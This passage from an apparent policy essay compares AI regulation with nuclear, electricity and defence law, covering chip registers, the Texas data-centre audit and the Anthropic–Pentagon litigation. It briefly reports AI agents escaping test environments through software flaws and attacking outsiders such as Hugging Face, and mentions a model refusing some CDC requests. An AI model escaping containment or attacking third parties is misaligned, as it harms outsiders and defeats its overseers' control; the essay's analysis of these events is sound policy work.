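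IAEA inspectors compare a country's records with what they find in its plants, take samples, and install seals and cameras. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers are not required to accept inspections, although they let the agency inspect some civilian sites. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared, and many countries have since agreed to wider access.

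The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not license reactors or punish anyone. National regulators decide whether a plant is safe, and the IAEA's board can report a country to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement. People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" often want an agency that would judge whether models are safe, which is much harder than the IAEA inspectors' main job of checking whether nuclear material has gone missing.

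### Chips and uranium

In an appendix to their study of compute, Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants make it suitable for a power station or, with further work, a bomb. In AI, factories make chips, and developers use them to train models of varying ability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and their products have peaceful and harmful uses. Inspectors can also measure the quality of uranium by its level of enrichment, and the quality of chips by how many operations they perform per watt.

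A chip is more like a centrifuge, one of the spinning machines that enrich uranium, than like uranium itself, because it does the processing. A data centre is therefore more like an enrichment plant. The analogy is still useful, since nuclear inspectors pay particular attention to enrichment plants. They want to know a country's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A regulator could make a similar estimate for an AI developer. A company with 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 290 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

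Chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in some ways. Their supply is more concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment on the main international list of nuclear export controls. Inspectors can also count chips exactly, without the measurement errors that occur at a uranium plant.

AI chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with the detectors that pick up smuggled uranium. Highly enriched uranium has so few uses that inspectors can guess a lot about an owner's plans from the stock alone, whereas a warehouse of AI chips might belong to a weather service, a film studio or a drug company. A register of AI chips could at least exclude phones and laptops, because Sastry and colleagues estimate that advanced AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 in 400,000 of all the chips produced in 2022.

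The analogy between uranium and model weights fails because weights can be copied. Stolen uranium leaves a shortfall in the plant's inventory, but a developer whose weights are copied still has them, so its records still balance. Weapon designs are also easy to copy, but Sastry and colleagues point out that a design has seldom been enough to make a bomb, because the builder still needs the material. Someone who obtains a model's weights has the finished product and can skip the training that inspectors were watching for.

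Nuclear accounting is therefore a precedent for a register of the largest collections of chips and, perhaps, for inspections to check it. It doesn't help track models once they are in circulation. The guards and fences around nuclear plants are a better example for protecting model weights. Belfield describes five levels of security that the research organisation RAND defined for AI developers. When he wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third level, which would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

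### No agreed way for a model to fail

A nuclear licence also depends on knowing what could go wrong, and even nuclear engineers have misjudged this. Regulators had concentrated on breaks in large pipes. Then in 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a small valve stuck open, operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. But the accident involved water, heat and fuel, which engineers understood, so regulators could correct their analysis.

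Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a frontier model. Testers can show that a model gives dangerous help or tries to escape, but they cannot work out from its weights that it never will. Experts also disagree about which failure matters most. Some worry about criminals misusing a model that works as designed, and others about a model that pursues aims its developer never intended. And unlike a reactor's design, a model's abilities are not set out on paper before it is built.

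Containment is easier to inspect than a model's safety, because engineers can list the ways out of a test environment, such as an open network connection, a stolen password or a flaw in an internal service, and check the barrier at each one. An official who had asked OpenAI for such a list before July 2026 might not have found the flaws its agents used, but she would have had specific barriers to examine. Nuclear regulation is therefore a much better template for setting conditions on how a company runs dangerous tests than for certifying that an AI model is safe.

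### An international agency for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that, like the IAEA, would spread the benefits of a technology and check that nobody misuses it. The agency would start with the safety institutes that several governments have set up. These institutes would evaluate models together, agree on common safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them. Later they would try out inspections of data centres.

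A separate Secure Chips Agreement would have the same role as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each advanced chip would carry a unique identity number, auditors would randomly check the chips' locations, and countries could import the chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. This copies part of the nuclear bargain, in which countries that give up weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

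The comparison with nuclear regulation supports inspecting AI data centres, because governments that distrust one another need a way to check each other's promises, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Inspectors would have to protect trade secrets, but nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads, and engineers have designed equipment that can confirm a fact about a warhead without revealing the warhead's design.

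The treaty's special treatment of the nuclear powers would be a bad model for AI. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on countries without nuclear weapons because their job is to stop the weapons from spreading. But the largest AI risks may come from countries that already have frontier developers. An agency that exempted the United States would have had no right to visit the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

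Belfield admits that his plan depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. The plan would be much less attractive if training methods improved sharply or if developers could spread a training run over many distant sites. Uranium enrichment has also become cheaper, but nobody expects individuals to be able to do it.

It is hard to say how much of the nuclear security record is due to inspections. Sastry and colleagues note that there has been no act of nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, but also that North Korea acquired the bomb and that today's rules grew out of a series of crises over several decades. The difficulty of making a bomb probably helped as much as the inspectors did. Once somebody has published an AI model's weights, there is no similar protection, because others can use the model without having to build it.

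### Is a frontier developer like an electricity company?

States control electricity companies mainly because the cost of wires makes supplying electricity a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose the wires for a town of 20,000 households cost $20 million a year, and the electricity itself costs $400 per household. One company can cover its costs by charging each household $1,400. If two companies each built a complete set of wires and served half the town, each would have to charge $2,400.

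Competition would waste money in this town, but a company without competitors could overcharge people who cannot do without electricity. Governments often solve this with a bargain. The company gets the sole right to serve an area. In return it must connect every customer who pays, on the same terms as similar customers, and a public commission controls its prices. American commissions have traditionally used a formula like this:

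permitted revenue = running costs + (investment × rate of return)

A company with running costs of $200 million, investments of $1 billion and a permitted return of 9% could collect $290 million a year.

Frontier AI has one feature of a natural monopoly. Training a model costs a great deal, and the developer can then sell the same model to millions of people. But AI customers are not tied to one supplier's wires, as electricity customers are. A business that dislikes OpenAI's prices can usually change some software and switch to a model from Anthropic or Google. When a developer publishes its weights, any company with enough chips can offer the same model, so those companies have to compete on price. The twelve-person hiring firm could even run a small open model on its own server.

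Price control can be legal even when suppliers compete. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the US Supreme Court let New York fix the price of milk, which many shops competed to sell. A legislature could probably control AI prices too, but it would need a better reason than the one that applies to electricity.

The usual formula would also reward developers for spending more. A developer that bought another $1 billion of chips could collect $90 million more in profit each year. Economists have long complained that the formula encourages electricity companies to build too much. In AI, it would reward companies for racing to train ever larger models, a race many supporters of regulation want to slow down.

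A general duty to serve fits AI even worse. An electricity company should not ask what customers do with power at home, but a careful AI developer should refuse a customer who wants help with a biological weapon. A narrower duty to give reasonable notice before withdrawing a model might be worthwhile. The hiring firm would need that notice if it had built its software around the model. Contract and competition law can require it without a public commission.

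These conclusions could change. Belfield expects the largest training runs of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which very few companies could raise. The case for controlling a developer's prices would be much stronger if it outlasted its competitors, open models fell far behind, and hospitals could not work without its product.

### Safety in Washington, economics in California

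American nuclear law also divides power between levels of government. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. An electricity company argued that federal law preempted the ban. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the ban, holding that Congress had kept radiation safety for the federal government but had left US states their traditional power over economic questions, like how much electricity they needed, what kind of plant should produce it and what customers should pay.

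California argued that nuclear plants with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down and leave customers with the bill. The Court accepted this reason and refused to look for a hidden one, although it said that a ban based on fear of radiation would have been invalid. The same ban could therefore be valid or invalid depending on why legislators passed it.

When a state law's validity depends on its purpose, legislators have a reason to disguise their motives. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that let the legislature block a nuclear plant from continuing to operate. The court concluded that legislators had acted out of concern for radiation safety and had looked for other words to describe it. In 2019 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining, and three justices in the majority warned judges against searching for motives at all.

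Congress could divide authority over AI in much the same way, making a federal agency responsible for the gravest dangers and US states responsible for land, water, electricity prices and most uses of AI. It could also let victims sue under state law, as the Supreme Court did in 1984 when it allowed punitive damages against a company whose plutonium had contaminated a worker, Karen Silkwood.

The nuclear precedent does not support leaving AI safety to the federal government now. In 1983 a federal commission was already licensing reactors, but no federal agency has a comparable duty to examine frontier models.

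Safety would also be harder to separate from economics in AI than in nuclear power, where radiation and electricity bills are distinct concerns. A single change to an AI model can affect both its dangers and its ordinary uses. If Colorado required a model to explain its hiring decisions, retraining it to comply might also change how it answered questions about chemistry. If federal law replaced state duties one by one, judges would not have to guess legislators' motives.

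### The pause in Texas

Governments can apply energy law to data centres directly, rather than by analogy, because data centres buy electricity. Belfield expects that a training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

In most of Texas, a large new customer applies to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid under the supervision of the Public Utility Commission. On 10 June, Governor Greg Abbott's office announced that he had told both bodies to make data centres pay for the electrical infrastructure they needed (*Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans From Data Center*, 2026). In a letter on 3 August, Abbott (2026) ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection before any more could be approved.

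ERCOT was considering requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record demand, and about 90% of that was for data centres. That share would be enough for some 85 training sites of the size Belfield describes, though developers often apply for more sites than they intend to build. Abbott also complained that some data centres had not answered an earlier survey about water and power. The auditors had to ask about tax breaks, generators, water, noise and ownership. The letter mentions no danger from AI models. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) notes that the order also covered cryptocurrency mining and cloud storage, and that sites with their own generators might escape it.

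ERCOT suspended "Batch Zero", its first joint study of large requests. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that the batch had 300 projects, 90% of them data centres, so about 30 projects of other kinds apparently had to wait too. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) warned that the pause would delay the long-term demand forecast and, in turn, the assessment of the grid's reliability. ERCOT did not ask to move its April 2027 deadline for the study's results.

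In September Abbott told Texas's environmental regulators to stop issuing permits for data centres too. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that they resumed issuing them in November, after his office told them that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affected communities. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* adds that SpaceX appeared to have since received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre.

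The audit was still unfinished on 3 December, when KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT planned to complete it by 10 December and present it a week later. The pause on grid approvals was apparently still in force. About 95% of the projects had answered the questions, a real improvement on the earlier survey, but only six of more than 400 had said they were willing to publish their answers.

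By then Abbott had lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. In *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens from data* (The Korea Times, 2026), she says that new projects should stop until laws protect residents. *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, on the blog Energy News Beat, reports that she doubts she can stop projects already approved. It also describes a bill, sponsored by a majority of the Texas Senate, that would set rules on cooling, water and the grid from September 2027.

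It is unclear whether a governor may do all this by letter, and Texas Policy Research took up the question soon after the order in *Texas Data Center Audit Raises Executive Authority Questions*. The governor appoints the utility commissioners, but the legislature gives them their powers, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the commission intends to ask for more. Counties are in a weaker position. According to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*, Hill County dropped its moratorium after developers sued, and a senior official in Angelina County said the county had no power to impose one.

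### May officials use electricity to slow AI?

Courts in many countries hold that officials may use a power only for the purposes for which the legislature granted it. Under this rule, a commission empowered to keep the grid reliable cannot use that power to regulate language models. A governor who wanted to deny data centres electricity because they thought AI was dangerous could face the same limit, and giving another reason might not avoid it. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked a plan to ask about citizenship in the national census because it found the government's stated reason contrived.

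If officials would also have delayed an aluminium smelter that asked for the same amount of electricity at the same place, their decision is about electricity. Texas's order passes this test fairly well, because data centres made up nine-tenths of the new demand and the letter covered every kind of data centre. Abbott's questions about water and noise also concern effects on neighbours. The order would have failed the test if it had exempted cryptocurrency mines with the same demand and stopped only companies that trained AI.

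Defenders of a broader power can point out that officials nearly always have mixed motives, and that the Supreme Court accepted California's economic reason in 1983 without looking for other motives. That is a fair reply about legality. It is also acceptable for a governor to be pleased that a sound decision about the grid slows AI. But if the grid has room for a data centre and its owner will pay the full cost, an official who still refuses because she fears AI is hiding her real reason from voters and the developer, who then cannot argue about it openly.

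Restricting electricity is also a poor way to slow AI. Cutting a data centre's supply to stop a dangerous training run could take down a hospital's records system hosted there, and the developer could switch to its own gas generators. A legislature that wants to slow AI should say so in a statute and defend its reasons. Emergencies are an exception. If AI agents were attacking outsiders from a data centre and its owner would not stop them, officials could cut the power, as anyone may act to stop a grave danger, although an order to shut down the agents would be more precise.

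| Feature that justifies energy regulation | Match with AI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| An accident can injure many people far away | Partial: agents have harmed outsiders, but no mass-casualty accident has occurred | Require containment and incident reports |
| The key input is scarce and easy to count | Good for frontier training, but weaker as methods improve | Register and inspect very large collections of chips, and review the rules often |
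| Thieves cannot copy the dangerous material | None for model weights | Protect weights from theft, and do not rely on accounting |
| Engineers agree on how failures happen | Poor for a model's behaviour, better for containment | Set conditions for dangerous tests, but do not certify models as safe in general |
| Rival governments need to check one another's promises | Good | Create an international inspectorate that covers the leading AI countries too |
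| One supplier is cheaper than several | Poor while customers have rival and open models | Use competition law, without price control |
| Customers cannot do without the service | Partial, and growing for some businesses | Require notice before withdrawal, but no general duty to serve |
| National safety and local economic questions are separable | Moderate | Divide specific duties once a federal safety regulator exists |
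| The grid has limited capacity | Complete, because data centres use the same grid | Allocate power and costs by rules that treat similar users alike |

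## Is defence regulation a sound model for AI?

States claim more power over defence than over energy or any other industry. A company that makes missile parts may need permission for each foreign sale, may have to fill the army's orders before anyone else's, and may never see the intelligence used to deny it a contract, whereas a company that wants to build a reactor can usually read the rules, see the evidence against its application and challenge a refusal in court. The US government has already used or threatened to use several of these defence powers against AI developers. As with reactors, the comparison justifies a power over AI only if the reasons for that power also apply to AI.

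### Why states claim so much over defence

Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force in its territory. A company with its own army could ignore the courts, so even Nozick's minimal state would forbid private armies. Threats in defence come mostly from abroad. A government cannot regulate or sue a foreign army and may have only hours to respond to an attack, so legislatures give the executive wide discretion. Governments also say they need secrecy, because a published list of an air force's weaknesses would help its enemies.

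These reasons apply to missiles, which are designed for governments and have almost no civilian use. Frontier models are general-purpose products that private companies build mainly for civilians.

The argument from force justifies state control over AI that is used as a weapon. If a company rented out AI agents that hacked into foreign power stations, the state could ban the service for the same reason that it bans private armies. The argument does not justify state control over customers who use the same model to prepare their tax returns.

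Foreign governments could steal a model's weights and use them for cyberattacks, which is a good reason to guard the weights. But it's a poor reason to deny a domestic developer a hearing, because the developer is subject to the courts and has the same rights as any other company. AI regulation also needs less secrecy than defence regulation. Officials may have to hide which flaw a model found in a warship's software, but they can publish the safety standard that civilian models must meet.

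### Export controls

An export control bars a company from sending something abroad without a licence. Such controls are based on the idea that a state may decide what leaves its territory, which hardly anyone disputes for weapons. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China.

American controls also cover some goods that never enter the United States. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders 50,000 of them from TSMC in Taiwan, whose factories use American machines and software. Under the foreign direct product rule, TSMC may need an American licence to deliver them. The United States claims jurisdiction because the chips are made with American technology, even though the designer, the factory and the chips are all foreign.

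The use of a state's technology abroad is a weaker basis for jurisdiction than territory or nationality. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment they made under American licences. European governments called this a breach of international law, and the United States gave up within months. Defenders of the modern rule, which covers foreign chips made with American machines, can describe it as a condition of using the machines, much like a condition of sale. That description fits best when the chips would clearly help a foreign army.

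The United States also briefly had a general control on model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The rule exempted published weights, so a company would have needed a licence to send an unpublished model to a partner abroad but not to publish the weights. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

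In January 2026 the department also relaxed its chip policy, agreeing to consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, when it would previously have expected to refuse them. Trump had said the government would take 25% of the revenue. This made the security argument less convincing, because a payment to the government does not make a dangerous chip safer. By late 2026 the United States was still restricting the most advanced chips through published rules. Its only publicly known restriction on a finished frontier model had been its short-lived order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

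### Compulsory production

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to fulfil it before its other contracts. If a film studio had booked 10,000 chips from a cloud provider and the army needed 4,000 of them, the provider would have to serve the army first, and the Act would protect the provider if the studio sued.

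The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" to include energy, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. In 2020 Trump used the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators. Someone who wilfully disobeys such an order can face a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to report large training runs relied on a different part of the Act, which lets the government collect information from industry.

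The Act rests on the functionalist argument that some ends are too urgent for a supplier to refuse. It also limits the government's power to compel suppliers. It does not apply to employment contracts, so the government can require a company to deliver but cannot use the Act to stop an engineer from resigning. The president may control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only if the material is scarce and essential to defence. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

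It is unclear whether the Act lets officials demand a product that a company does not make. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, but forbid it from giving the government worse terms than comparable customers. A developer that refused to sell a model without its usual restrictions could argue that it makes no such product. Officials could reply that the software is the same and only the contract differs. That reply would fail if the developer had to retrain the model to remove its refusals.

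A similar question arose in 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple objected that the order would force it to create a dangerous tool. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the request, so no higher court decided whether Apple was right.

### The state as customer and as ruler

A government that buys AI acts partly as an ordinary customer. In 1940 the US Supreme Court said that the government, like a private person, may choose whom it deals with and on what terms. The army can therefore reject a model that refuses too many requests without relying on a theory of political authority.

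Even as a customer, a government has duties that a private buyer lacks. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a man who hauled rubbish for a Kansas county said the county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, although judges must weigh the contractor's freedom of speech against the government's interests as a customer.

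A government acts as a ruler when it tells other people whom they may do business with. A hospital can stop buying from a software company, but it cannot order other hospitals to do the same. A government official needs legal authority to give such an order.

A very large customer can also shape an industry through its contracts. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Developers could decline the work, but those that wanted defence business would have to build and license their models with the clause in mind. Congress could use the same method to promote safety, for instance by letting agencies buy frontier models only from developers that admit outside auditors.

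### Emergency powers

In an emergency, an executive may claim powers that it lacks in ordinary times. The argument is that a legislature cannot meet quickly enough, so the powers should cover only what cannot wait. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), because neither the Constitution nor any statute had given him that power. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, which had earlier declined to authorise such seizures.

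Presidents now usually rely on statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block transactions in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The Act exempts the exchange of informational materials, which could help a researcher who shares a model. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not authorise Trump's tariffs. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but this is a weak limit, since presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year.

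The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights during a war or emergency that threatens "the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. In 2004 Britain's highest court rejected the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, partly because the government left equally dangerous British suspects free. A court could use similar reasoning against an order that shut down one developer's model and left an equally dangerous one running.

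### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War) involved threats of compulsion as well as the government's power as a buyer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that kill without human control.

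In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

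At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

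Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. It argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions, had given it no chance to respond, and was using laws against sabotage to win a contract dispute.

The department argued that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Nobody can tell from a model's weights everything it will do, so the department feared that Anthropic might hide new restrictions in a later version.

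Anthropic showed that it could not see, change or switch off a model it had delivered, and that the department tested each version before using it. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the operation. The department eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle, the most frightening part of Michael's assessment.

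### Two statutes and two rulings

The early rulings went in opposite directions. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the supply of AI during a war.

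Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair procedure, and that the company was not an "adversary" likely to sabotage anything. Officials had not discussed any milder measure, although the statute required them to, and the risk assessment came from the man negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Lin left the department free to end its own contracts with the company.

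Anthropic argued, relying on *Youngstown*, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using Claude, but Lin found that it had not shown this. Her ruling therefore leaves room for a president to tell agencies what to buy, if he isn't retaliating for speech and follows the proper procedure.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", which they considered irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this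 statute required malice too.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Ruling | Unlawful (California, 27 August 2026) | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026) |
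| Result | A permanent injunction protects Anthropic | The department may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

The two courts agreed about more than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, and its ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with civilian agencies. But the courts disagreed about speech. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the D.C. Circuit majority thought the designation was caused by Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than its public advocacy.

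The majority also held that the department's failure to follow the required procedure before acting made no difference. This holding is the least convincing part of the decision. A chance to reply is most useful when officials have misunderstood something, and the department had misunderstood whether Anthropic could control Claude after delivery.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" is linguistically plausible but has worrying consequences. Every careful developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with a biological weapon, so under this reading almost any of them could count as a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that a power people associated with hostile suppliers may now apply to domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. The department can reply that a soldier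 who relies on a model faces the same danger whether it fails because someone sabotaged it or because its developer trained it to refuse on principle.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

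### May a state compel a developer to serve its army?

Neither court had to decide whether the government could compel Anthropic to help, because Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The dispute still shows the obstacles to such an order.

Hegseth was right that a company should not decide how a democracy fights. On Christiano's theory, that decision belongs to citizens and their representatives, and a supplier that changed a delivered model during a battle would take it from them. But a supplier that refuses to sell for a particular purpose leaves the government free to buy from somebody else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from", and if that was true, the department did not need to compel Anthropic.

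Compulsion would be easier to justify if only one model could do an urgent defensive job, such as finding the flaw that an enemy was using to shut down hospitals. A functionalist could then treat the developer like the owner of the only boat near a drowning man, and even Simmons would let people use the boat to save him.

Defenders of a broader power can argue that if a government may conscript a 19-year-old to risk his life, it may also make a company sell software. The argument is serious, but democracies conscript people under statutes that apply to everyone in the same position, and many excuse conscientious objectors. An order aimed at one company after a public quarrel has neither feature. A company's claim to an exemption is weaker than a pacifist's because a company has no conscience of its own, but its engineers do, and they should be free to leave.

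Anthropic's restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance also raise different questions. Whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon is partly a technical question. Anthropic knew more about the model and the department knew more about combat, so on Raz's test neither could simply claim authority over the other. The government should at least test the model in that role before overriding Anthropic's warning. How far officials may watch Americans is a question for Congress, and neither Amodei nor Hegseth had an electoral mandate to settle it. A contract clause that allows every lawful use gives citizens no protection beyond what the law already provides.

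A state may compel a developer to provide an existing service if a legislature has authorised it, the need is urgent and no willing supplier can meet it. The state should pay the developer, set an end date and let a court review the order. Making a company retrain a model to kill or spy would need a much stronger justification, because the company would have to create a new danger rather than supply a product it already sells.

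### Frontier models as strategic assets

Some people think frontier models will matter so much to national power that governments should control or own them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private companies could not keep superintelligence safe from foreign spies, and predicted that the US government would take over its development. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AI as capable as humans through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

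Public ownership could solve some problems that regulation cannot. If the state owned both companies in the earlier example of a race, it would gain nothing by releasing one model before the other, so it could take the time to test both. It could protect the weights as it protects warheads, and the public would share in the profits. The US nuclear programme is a precedent. The government owned the wartime plutonium plant that DuPont built and ran for a fee of one dollar, and private companies could not own reactors until 1954.

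A plutonium plant, however, had one customer and one purpose. A government that owned every frontier model would control a tool that journalists, opposition parties and courts use in their daily work. It would also regulate the models and be their most powerful user. If its officials wanted to use the models to watch their critics, there would be no independent developer to refuse. American law would require the government to pay owners fair compensation for taking over their models, which would be enormously expensive.

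A state could get many of the benefits of nationalisation with less power. It could require strong security for model weights and build a public model to compete with private ones, as public broadcasters compete with private channels. It could also review foreign investment in developers, as several governments already do. Companies would still race each other under these measures, but nationalisation would not end racing either, because countries would continue to compete.

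Treating AI as a defence matter also weakens the institutions that normally check officials. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was involved. After *Loper Bright*, judges in ordinary regulatory cases decide for themselves what a statute means. Officials may therefore be able to win a case they would otherwise lose if they describe it as a matter of national security. Legislators also cannot easily oversee a programme when most of them are not allowed to read its documents.

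Courts do have reasons for this deference, since judges know little about military operations and a mistake could get people killed. Those reasons are strong when a judge reviews how an army uses a model in battle, but much weaker when she reviews what a civilian company may sell to other civilians. She needs no military knowledge to ask whether officials gave the company a hearing.

Rivalry between countries is an unreliable argument because it can be used to justify opposite policies. A government that fears China can restrict a powerful model so that China cannot copy it, or speed up the model's release so that China does not get ahead. It can tighten safety rules because an accident would help its rival, or drop them because they slow development. In a single meeting, Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to the supply chain and as a company the country could not do without.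 Officials who appeal to rivalry should have to explain why rivalry justifies their policy rather than the opposite one, and what evidence would change their minds.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a government that raced openly to dominate the world with AI might provoke its rivals to sabotage its data centres. A policy meant to protect national security could then leave the country less secure.

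### The European exclusion

European law leaves most defence matters to the member states. The EU's treaties make national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State", which is why the AI Act exempts systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

The Act exempts AI systems only when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If police borrow a military surveillance system to look for burglars, the Act applies to that use. A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to military and civilian customers must still follow the rules for such models. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied when member states ordered telephone companies to keep customers' data for national security.

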